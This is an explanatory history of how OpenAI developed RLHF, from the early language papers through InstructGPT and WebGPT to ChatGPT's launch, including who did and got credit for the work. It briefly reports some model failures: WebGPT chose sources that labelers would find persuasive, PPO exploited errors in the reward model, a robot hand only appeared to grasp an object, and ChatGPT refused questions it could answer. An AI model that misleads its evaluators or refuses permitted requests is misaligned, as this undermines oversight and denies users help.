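Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days), in addition to the researchers' own time. The researchers recommended studying the models' potential harms thoroughly before giving users access, since Reddit posts often contain offensive or biased material. They also warned that people could use the same technique to make models more manipulative. "Production-ready" probably meant only that the engineering worked, not that these particular models were ready for customers.

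Some of Christiano's team then started applying the results in production. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team. Others on Christiano's team began work on summarizing whole books, where people need a model's help to judge the summaries.

### The departures

By then Irving had left for DeepMind, and Christiano had taken over his team. Irving co-wrote the September 2019 paper but not the September 2020 one, which lists him in its acknowledgments for guidance on earlier versions of the project, so he probably left between the two.

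Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. They included Tom Brown, who had worked with him on the 2019 paper, and Ben Mann, who had helped train the base models for the 2020 one. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over the team.

The two language papers have eleven authors in total, four of whom had left OpenAI by mid-2021: Irving, Amodei, Brown and Christiano. Long Ouyang, Wu and Lowe were still there, working on InstructGPT. Radford and Chelsea Voss almost certainly were too, because OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists both as contributors. It is less clear whether Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon had stayed. Both are named on the book-summarization paper of September 2021, but so is Christiano, who had left months earlier.

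Both of the team's leaders had left, along with Amodei, who had managed Christiano in 2017. But at least five of their co-authors remained and knew how to use the method.

### Who owned the work

Safety researchers still set the goal. OpenAI described the 2019 project as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", and introduced the 2020 project as part of its work on safety. But both projects also aimed to make language models more useful, and it would be hard to say which purpose a given experiment served. Ziegler and colleagues called human reward learning for language important "both from a capability and safety perspective", and in 2020 OpenAI said that in the short term it wanted to see whether feedback could improve its models on useful tasks.

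Unlike the 2017 paper, which was a joint project with DeepMind, both language papers came from researchers employed by OpenAI. The team, led first by Irving and then by Christiano, ran the RLHF training itself, but by 2020 it relied on colleagues outside the project for the base models and much of the computing infrastructure.

The biggest change between the 2019 and 2020 projects was that the researchers took more control of the feedback. In 2019 they wrote the instructions and supplied examples, but Scale chose the labelers and did most of the checking. In 2020 the researchers trained the labelers, built the labeling website, and decided which labelers to keep. Customers had no part in either project, since all the prompts came from existing datasets of fiction, news and Reddit posts.

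There was no product to release, and neither paper says who approved what OpenAI published. In 2019 OpenAI released some of the labels and code that worked only with a much smaller version of GPT-2. In 2020 it released all the comparisons and code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

Both papers name only OpenAI as the authors' employer, but they acknowledge outside work. The 2019 paper took its KL penalty from research by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. It also cites a concurrent project by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who trained a news summarizer on human ratings. The 2019 acknowledgments thank Scale's staff for the data collection without naming any labelers, while the 2020 paper thanks 36 contractors by name.

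## InstructGPT: the method enters OpenAI's commercial API

OpenAI's first commercial product was an API (application programming interface), a paid service that let other companies' software send text to GPT-3 and get a continuation back. Customers mostly wanted the model to act on their text, but GPT-3 was a base model and often continued it instead. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, someone asks in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replies with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, the version OpenAI trained on human feedback, writes the story.

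InstructGPT grew out of the summarization project, through the production effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead. The summarization paper came out in September 2020. OpenAI put the first InstructGPT model on its API as a beta four months later, in January 2021, according to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of the later models.

### Whose project it was

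The paper's title page marks nine of its twenty authors as primary: Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang, Diogo Almeida, Carroll Wainwright, Pamela Mishkin, Christiano, Leike and Lowe. A footnote calls the work "a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team" and names Lowe and Leike as the team leads. This fits Christiano's account, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, of one team that had become two, both of which evidently still counted as Alignment. Christiano is a primary author although he had left OpenAI more than a year before the paper appeared.

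The title page lists no teams for the other eleven authors, so their publicly known jobs are the best guide. Peter Welinder and Fraser Kelton were managers on the product side. Sandhini Agarwal and Mishkin worked on policy, as had Amanda Askell before she left for Anthropic. John Schulman was a reinforcement learning researcher and the lead author of the PPO paper. Jacob Hilton had worked on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to answer questions using a web browser.

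The paper does not list individual contributions, so it is unclear whether the product managers helped design the study or mainly provided access to customers and their prompts. The acknowledgments thank Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, and "the entire OpenAI supercomputing team" for infrastructure to train and deploy the models, and the communications staff for help with the release. They also thank 39 labelers by name.

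### Prompts from paying customers

OpenAI needed examples of instructions to train InstructGPT, but the API received few because customers had learned to write prompts that worked with GPT-3. Someone who wanted baby names would start a numbered list with "Alfred" and "Theo" and let GPT-3 continue it, whereas with InstructGPT they could ask for five ideas.

The team therefore had labelers write the first prompts. For some, the labelers wrote any task they could think of, and for others they wrote an instruction with several worked examples. They based the rest on uses that people had described when applying for API access. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first turned their applications into vague task descriptions. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material by supervised fine-tuning alone and released it in beta. Customers then sent it instructions, which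 the team could use to train its successors.

The researchers took prompts from the Playground, a web page where developers try out models by hand, rather than from customers' finished products, because consent was easier to get there. Every time someone switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert explained that OpenAI might use their prompts to train later versions. The researchers capped each customer at about 200 prompts, removed many near-duplicates, and filtered personal information out of the training data. If a customer's prompts were in the test set, they kept that customer's prompts out of the training set.

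They ended up with three datasets:

| Dataset | What labelers supplied for each prompt | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | An example answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of four to nine outputs | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89 percent of the prompts that the example answers were written for, although OpenAI's announcement describes those prompts as submitted by customers. The labelers' prompts were less varied than that figure suggests, because the researchers could make several prompts from one instruction by choosing different worked examples. In the later stages, customers supplied 80 percent of the prompts for the reward model and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

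### Choosing and instructing the labelers

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Customers' prompts sometimes touched on sex, violence or politics, so the researchers screened candidates for how well they handled sensitive material. They checked whether candidates flagged the same texts and ranked outputs in much the same order as they did, with a loose cutoff of 75 percent agreement. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, looking for a score of about six out of seven. They asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge, because they could not legally hire by demographic group.

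This screening favored people who already agreed with the researchers. To see how much that mattered, the team hired a second group of labelers who did not go through the screening and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the screening probably does not explain the results.

Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Two labelers judging the same pair of outputs agreed about 73 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other. To save money, the team had only one person judge most comparisons, so where labelers would have disagreed, the reward model was usually trained on one person's opinion.

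The researchers changed their written instructions to labelers during the project. When labelers produced training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that doing the same in training would have required hard decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later.

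For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions also told labelers to ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Labelers marked whether each output would be inappropriate coming from such an assistant. A product manager could have written this standard as easily as a safety researcher. An earlier version of the form had asked whether the output was potentially harmful, but the team dropped that question because labelers had to guess how someone would use the text.

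### What labelers preferred

The researchers trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three, because a 175-billion-parameter one was less stable in training and needed far more computing power.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time (±3 points). This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which does better when a prompt begins with text that shows it how to follow instructions. Lowe and Almeida therefore competed to find the best opening text, spending an hour each. Almeida won with the text that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 had this help.

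Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. The 85 percent figure is for the largest InstructGPT, not the small one.

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of the improvement. In the March 2022 version of the paper, InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The later steps clearly helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reward model had learned from 2.6 times as many prompts as the supervised model, most of them from real customers. The supervised model might have closed some of the gap if labelers had spent the same amount of time on it, using customers' prompts.

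The researchers worried that prompts written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 they had fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 78 percent of the time against the FLAN version and 79 percent against the T0 version. The researchers give two reasons. Academic collections favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The public collections may also lack the variety of real requests. The comparison may be the paper's most important commercial result, because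 it means a company with customers could collect training data that an academic group could not easily match.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and obedience

For some tasks, such as summarizing a document, an answer should contain only information from the prompt. The InstructGPT models made up information in 21 percent of their answers on such tasks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The results were weaker on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the introduction to the March 2022 version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues claimed that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the version they presented at a conference later that year, they wrote only that it did so "more often". The results sections of both versions describe the improvements as small but significant, which is the better wording to rely on. The smallest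 InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were prompted to continue text respectfully. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when both were prompted to write toxic text. InstructGPT was also no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

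These results make sense if the training mostly taught the model to follow instructions. The trained model is more polite when a user wants polite text and more abusive when a user wants abuse. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the models' greatest limitation may be that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm, which is roughly what one would expect from training data in which helpfulness came first.

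The labelers' instructions probably influenced the model in smaller ways too. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answers that nobody can predict this accurately and lists the factors involved. The researchers suspected that labelers had rewarded such hedging because the instructions asked them to reward humility about uncertain facts. The model also tends to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offers several theories. The researchers attributed this to a lack of such questions in the training data.

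### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance lost, or the extra resources needed, when making a model aligned. The first InstructGPT models trained with PPO had an alignment tax, as they did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and a French-to-English translation test.

Ouyang and colleagues thought this mattered for safety as well as for customers. If alignment makes a model worse at things people care about, developers have a reason to use the unaligned version.

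Their remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The full objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(z)\big]$$

where *R* is the reward after the KL penalty, as before, and *z* is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The second term rises when the model gives a higher probability to such passages, and the coefficient γ sets how much this counts. The team used a γ of 27.8 and fed in eight pretraining passages for every answer that the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

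The researchers also tried a simpler fix, a larger KL penalty, which keeps the new model closer to the old one. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell a lot. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures how far the model has moved in its answers to customers' prompts. It does not directly protect skills that those prompts rarely use, and it holds back the changes that labelers wanted. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material than the prompts do.

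Mixing in this text reduced the performance losses on every test without making labelers like the model less, and the new model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. These results suggest that the alignment tax was low but not quite zero. OpenAI was more upbeat in its announcement, writing that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities".

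### What each side gained

OpenAI's product teams got a model that was easier to use. Customers no longer had to write a request as if it were the start of a document, and the model better followed explicit limits, such as an answer of two paragraphs.

They also had a way to make a small, cheap model more useful. At release, the InstructGPT models cost between $0.0008 and $0.06 per thousand tokens depending on speed and capability, according to the newsletter article *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*. The most expensive cost 75 times as much as the cheapest, so a customer who was happy with a smaller model could save a lot of money. Nobody has published figures on how many switched.

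The training also took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, which gave alignment research a commercial justification. OpenAI's announcement describes the process as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by careful prompting.

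The alignment researchers gained real users. They complained that earlier alignment research had been rather abstract, confined to theory, toy problems or public datasets. Now they could see what people asked for and where a technique failed, and they thought this would also force them to keep up with progress in machine learning. They also had a demonstration that RLHF worked on ordinary requests. Several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people, including debate and iterated amplification, use RLHF as a component, and it would be hard to build on if it failed on such requests.

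The researchers acknowledged that improving current models does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. In almost all of this work, a labeler could judge an output by reading it. The researchers left outputs that were too hard to judge this way to the book-summarization project.

Working with customers also brought their interests into the training. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which its users might not want. For most of the project, OpenAI chose the customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward the employees' networks.

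### The announcement and the models behind it

OpenAI announced on January 27, 2022 that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API. Lowe and Leike, who signed the announcement, wrote that the models were trained "using techniques developed through our alignment research" and that this was the first time the company had applied that research to its product. They presented alignment and usefulness as much the same thing, arguing that GPT-3 was not aligned with its users because it predicted text from the internet instead of safely doing what those users wanted.

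OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement names RLHF as the core technique, but a footnote says the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI planned to describe in a later publication.

OpenAI described the difference in an index of its models for researchers, which it published in late 2022 and has since taken down. Readers summarized it at the time in the discussion under *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post. Together with what the paper says about the first beta model, it gives this picture of the main instruction-following models:

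| Name on the API | Base model | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on labelers' example answers |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on example answers and top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Same as text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |

OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 "FeedME". Labelers rated outputs from one to seven for overall quality, and the developers kept only those rated seven. The model then learned to imitate these outputs, along with answers that people had written. Human judgment still decided what the model learned, but the method used no reward model or reinforcement learning. It also discarded answers rated six along with those rated one, whereas a reward model could have learned from a ranking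 that the sixes were better.

The footnote in the announcement fits this description well. The InstructGPT labelers rated all outputs from one to seven before ranking them, so OpenAI already had the ratings FeedME needs. The new default in January 2022 was almost certainly text-davinci-001. If so, customers were by then using models built on the alignment team's feedback data, but the reinforcement learning in the paper did not reach the API's main model until text-davinci-003 in November 2022.

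OpenAI has not explained the choice. The computing required may have been one reason, since PPO took about twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning for the largest model in the paper. Customers may also have received some of the effect of RLHF indirectly. According to a forum user who asked him, Leike said the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If that mix included PPO models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained partly to imitate them.

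The shared name misled people outside the company. Ouyang and colleagues use "InstructGPT" for models trained with PPO, but "instruct" on the API covered every method in the table. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for the strangely uniform answers of text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF. Many early conclusions about RLHF's effects on language models may need the same correction if they come from experiments on text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002.

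It is less clear how much the switch to PPO changed in practice. In a comment under his own post, Christiano called the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest, citing head-to-head comparisons he had seen. The 73 percent win rate in the paper looks larger, but it was measured against a model that had only imitated people's example answers. Imitating the best outputs of earlier models, as text-davinci-002 did, is probably a stronger method, so both claims could be true.

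### Who owned InstructGPT

With the earlier projects, the safety researchers held nearly everything except the base models and computers. With InstructGPT, they had to share.

The alignment team set the goal of aligning general-purpose systems and chose the criteria for labelers. But it applied those criteria to whatever customers asked for, and it put helpfulness first in training. The paper gives a research reason for this choice, so the choice doesn't show that the product teams dictated it, though a product team would probably have done the same.

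The alignment team's two leads and most of the primary authors ran the research, using GPT-3 as the base model, with support from the company's supercomputing staff. At least two product managers were co-authors, unlike on the earlier RLHF papers.

Control of the feedback was the most divided, because the researchers hired and instructed the labelers and set up the rankings, but the prompts came through the API. The alignment team's research now depended on the product. If OpenAI had closed the Playground or stopped asking for consent, the researchers would have lost all their prompts for reinforcement learning and most of those for the reward model.

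Neither the paper nor the announcement says who decided to release the models. The product teams ran the API, and a new default affects every paying customer, so these teams must at least have agreed to the change. The alignment team trained the models to behave better, and OpenAI as a company kept safeguards outside them, such as reviewing customers' applications before they went live, filtering outputs and watching for misuse.

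The alignment team received most of the public credit. Its two leads signed the announcement, and OpenAI told customers that the better models came from alignment research. Welinder and Kelton appear among the other authors, with no description of their contributions.

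## ChatGPT: a reinforcement-learning team builds the product model

Besides the alignment team, a reinforcement learning team led by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had moved into language models and was using RLHF. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-2 had not entirely convinced him, and that he and his team made the move only after GPT-3. In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he said he had "decided to jump on the bandwagon" of the safety team's RLHF research because he saw its potential.

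His team used the method on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) thank the safety researchers Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting that they work on factual errors.

### A model that looks things up

WebGPT used a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a short description of its current state, including the question and the part of the page it had reached. It replied with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The system carried out the command and wrote a new description, which was the model's only record of its earlier steps. The system also stored each quoted passage as a reference. When the model ended its browsing or reached a limit, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from the question and the stored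 passages.

The references were mainly for the labelers. Checking whether a claim is true can take expertise and a lot of searching, but checking whether a quoted passage supports it is much easier. Safety researchers had worried about evaluators being misled since the simulated robot hand that only appeared to hold an object. References did not solve this problem completely. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewarded the model for picking sources that labelers would find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence. They suggested that debate might help, with models looking for evidence for and against a claim.

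GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so contractors first answered about 6,000 questions using a graphical version of the browser, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models. The researchers trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

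The reinforcement learning team used WebGPT's reward model in two ways. One was to train the model further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, called rejection sampling or best-of-n, needs no further training, because the model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for PPO. Combining the two methods added little, so the team's best version of WebGPT used rejection sampling without reinforcement learning.

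On the reward model's scale, a 1-point difference means a 73 percent preference, so a 68 percent preference is worth about 0.75 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations added only about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, the team would have needed more than fifty times as many demonstrations to get the same improvement from imitation alone.

Nakano and colleagues give several possible reasons for PPO's weaker result. A model that tries 64 times can visit many more websites, and the reward model can choose among the finished answers. PPO also needs more tuning and exploits errors in the reward model more easily. But best-of-64 takes about 64 times as much computing for every question, while PPO's extra computing is done during training. This difference matters a great deal for a free chatbot and is probably one reason ChatGPT used PPO.

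In 56 percent of cases, labelers preferred the best model's answers to those of the contractors it had imitated. Imitation alone would not normally get a model above 50 percent, so training on comparisons probably helped. For a test against the highest-voted Reddit answers, the researchers removed the references and hired new contractors who had not seen their detailed instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69 percent of the time. This result is less impressive, because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers.

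WebGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods on which InstructGPT had improved only a little. Its answers were true 75 percent of the time, and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. Some failures came from relying on bad websites. One answer was that a person can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

Schulman, Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and Suchir Balaji led the project together and ran all the data collection. Three of InstructGPT's primary authors, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Xu Jiang, advised them, and Wu and Jiang also contributed code. The two teams worked on different models but knew each other's methods well.

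### From question answering to a general assistant

Schulman told Patel that dialogue was a natural next step, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes has to respond with a clarifying question. After the first version of WebGPT, his team therefore began work on a conversational assistant using GPT-3.5, a base model that finished training in early 2022.

The assistant could still browse the web at first. But GPT-3.5 could answer so much without the browser that browsing was not the most interesting feature, and the team gave it less attention. They also found that the model was good at helping with code. By then they were building something more general than a search tool or a companion. Google had already described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman thought of them as mostly for fun, since they took on personas and could not do work such as rewriting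 his code.

For much of 2022 the chat work was a side project. What Schulman called OpenAI's "flagship RL effort" was still instruction following, because those models were the ones in production. GPT-4 finished training in August, and its first fine-tuned versions used the instruction-following team's methods and software. These versions were occasionally brilliant, but they also made things up and sometimes produced what he called "pretty unhinged outputs". Schulman said people forgot about chat for a while. His team kept working on it and eventually combined the chat data with the instruction data.

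Schulman thought that chat also made the labelers' job clearer. The instruction "Complete this text in a helpful way" is vague enough that sensible people can interpret it differently, but most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. He believed this gave the model a more coherent personality and made it better at recognizing its own limits.

A product group reached the idea of a general assistant by a different route. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, described its origins to Lenny's Newsletter. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of the interview, OpenAI wanted feedback directly from consumers because API feedback came through other companies, and changing a model could break their software. Volunteers from across OpenAI spent a couple of months building prototypes for particular jobs, such as meeting bots and coding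 tools. Users kept trying to use each prototype for everything else the model could do, so the group decided to release something open-ended.

The group called this product the "super assistant", and ChatGPT's server code is still named "SA Server". Schulman's team had a chat model that few people outside the company had used, and Turley's group could give the public access to it.

This also explains why people disagree about how long ChatGPT took to build. Schulman's team had worked on the model for most of a year. The ten days Turley talks about run from the decision to release it to the launch.

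### How the training differed from InstructGPT's

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it used the same methods, with slightly different data collection. For the example answers, InstructGPT's labelers had responded to prompts, while ChatGPT's labelers, whom OpenAI called AI trainers, wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see model-written suggestions as they wrote.

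OpenAI then converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue and mixed it with the new conversations. It presumably did the conversion by treating each prompt as a user's message and each answer as the assistant's reply. ChatGPT was therefore trained to imitate some material that the alignment team had collected for the API. OpenAI did not publish the proportions of the two datasets.

To train the reward model, OpenAI randomly selected messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers. A model wrote several alternatives to each message, and trainers ranked them. The reward formulas are the same for chat, except that the prompt, *x*, is the whole conversation before the selected message.

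This matters because many messages make sense only in context. In a sample from the launch post, a user asks for help with faulty code, ChatGPT asks whether it is the entire program, and the user replies that it is only part. A reward model given only that last message could not distinguish a good response from a bad one, or learn that asking the question had been helpful.

The final stage was PPO against the reward model. OpenAI repeated the process several times, as the alignment team had done. Schulman told Patel that one round of fine-tuning on human-written text would not have been enough, because it is hard for a model to match such text perfectly, even when the text is good. A developer without reinforcement learning would need something similar, such as having people repeatedly edit the model's outputs.

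Labelers influenced ChatGPT in ways nobody had planned. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history for MIT Technology Review, Leike said that nobody had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which early users saw constantly, but that labelers had ranked answers containing it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, added that the labelers had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but also began to prefer answers that fit their own ideas of good practice.

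In the launch post, OpenAI listed several problems with the method. Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth", so the model could write convincing nonsense. Training it to be more careful made it refuse questions it could answer. Imitating people could also mislead it, because the right answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the person writing the example knows. The model was also long-winded, partly because trainers preferred answers that looked thorough. The summarization team had found much the same preference two years earlier.

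### The decision to launch

By autumn 2022, 30 to 40 friends and family members were testing the chat model. Schulman told Manke that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Staff were not very excited either, because they had already seen GPT-4.

Some executives worried that a rival would upstage OpenAI by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that rumors had circulated at OpenAI that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was developing a chatbot. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. People who have spoken under their own names usually say that OpenAI wanted feedback from the public, which is also the reason given in the launch post. OpenAI could have had both motives, but wanting feedback is the more flattering one to give in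 an interview.

The night before the launch, OpenAI still had "a real decision" to make about whether to go ahead, as Turley and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recounted on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had asked the model ten difficult questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. At about that time, the group also changed the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT.

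OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". Expectations were low. Khaleej Times reported that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, and noted that Meta's BlenderBot had flopped and its Galactica had lasted three days. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote a year later that the team expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, as Business Insider reported. According to the *Atlantic* passage reproduced by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman announced a million within five days.

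OpenAI had not prepared for a hit. The company ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and the site was often down. The podcast's host recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff at the Christmas party that he expected the interest to fade.

Hao and Warzel also reported that many employees, "including those in safety functions", did not realize that ChatGPT had launched. OpenAI's safety staff could still have known about the model, and Leike certainly did. He told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups tested it as well. "Everybody" is probably an exaggeration, and someone could have tested the model without knowing its launch date. "Safety functions" might also mean the people who watched for misuse of OpenAI's products, who would have had a more urgent need to know about the launch.

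The team based its safety case for releasing ChatGPT on a comparison with models that were already public. Agarwal told Heaven that the team had not thought of it as a completely new risk, since it produced the same kinds of unwanted output as GPT-3.5, which customers already had. Schulman said that limited tests had shown it to be somewhat more factual and safer than other models, "so we decided to go ahead with the release". The comparison was a reasonable way to judge the text the model could write, but it was little help in predicting what would happen when millions of people used it. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much they would care about its politics.

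### What the board knew

Most of OpenAI's board may have had no warning of ChatGPT's launch. Helen Toner, a director when ChatGPT launched, said on a podcast in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) wrote in The Verge's live coverage of the trial that she was not surprised at the time because she was used to the board not being well informed.

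Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern that the launch went ahead without any communication with the board. She said it was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally.

Both witnesses have an interest in the dispute. Toner voted to remove Altman in 2023, and Musk's lawyers called Zilis to testify. But Toner had given the same account two years before the trial, and Zilis had sent Altman a supportive message after his removal, so they were hardly allies against him. Their account is probably right about the outside directors. It cannot be literally true of the whole board, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors, and Sutskever had been testing the model the night before.

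### Comparing the lists of names

The ChatGPT launch post ends with 87 names and no job descriptions. Nine of them also appear among the twenty authors of the InstructGPT paper: Schulman, Hilton, Ouyang, Ryan Lowe, Carroll Wainwright, Diogo Almeida, Katarina Slama, Leike and Agarwal. Comparing the ChatGPT list with the earlier RLHF papers gives this result:

| Paper | Authors | Also on the ChatGPT list | Among its first twelve names |
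|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (games and robots, 2017) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ziegler and colleagues (first language paper, 2019) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Stiennon and colleagues (summarization, 2020) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT, 2021) | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT, 2022) | 20 | 9 | 2 |

The first twelve names deserve a separate column because they look like a core team. Schulman comes first, and the next eleven are in alphabetical order by first name, after which the alphabetical order stops. Schulman and Hilton are the only two of the twelve who were also InstructGPT authors, and neither was among that paper's nine primary authors.

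Five of those nine are on the list: Ouyang (31st), Lowe (37th), Wainwright (41st), Almeida (42nd) and Leike (49th). Turley is 25th. The order after the first twelve probably has some meaning, but OpenAI does not explain it, and Brockman, who was the company's president, is 53rd. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the alignment team contributed and that OpenAI did not place its members in the leading group.

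The list for ChatGPT, the product that made the method famous, doesn't include Christiano or Welinder and Kelton, the two product managers who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Leike is the only person on the list who co-wrote the 2017 paper, and he worked on it at DeepMind rather than OpenAI.

### Who received the credit

Unlike the InstructGPT announcement, the ChatGPT post names only "OpenAI" as its author and does not mention alignment, though it credits RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. It cites the safety researchers' summarization paper once, along with a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton, as a reference for the "well-known over-optimization issues" behind one of ChatGPT's faults.

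Journalists and interviewers credited whoever led the part they were interested in. Patel said Schulman had led the creation of ChatGPT, and Manke described him as head of the reinforcement learning team that developed it. The venture capital firm a16z credited Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, with overseeing its development and release. Lenny's Newsletter introduced Turley as part of the hackathon team that "shipped ChatGPT in just 10 days". Each of these descriptions is misleading on its own about who built ChatGPT, though none is exactly wrong.

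Heaven gave a broader picture by interviewing Schulman, Leike, Agarwal and Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project. Heaven called RLHF the product's "secret sauce" but did not say who had developed it or mention Christiano. But when Manke asked Schulman how he had come up with the idea of applying RLHF to ChatGPT, Schulman began with the 2017 paper, named Christiano as its first author and explained the safety team's reasons for the work.

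### Who owned the chat model

For the first time in this history, safety researchers did not lead the project. Schulman's team wanted an assistant that people would find useful, and Turley's group wanted a consumer product. Safety aims remained, but as requirements for an assistant that another team was building. Schulman cared a lot about factual errors, and Leike's criteria included being truthful and nontoxic.

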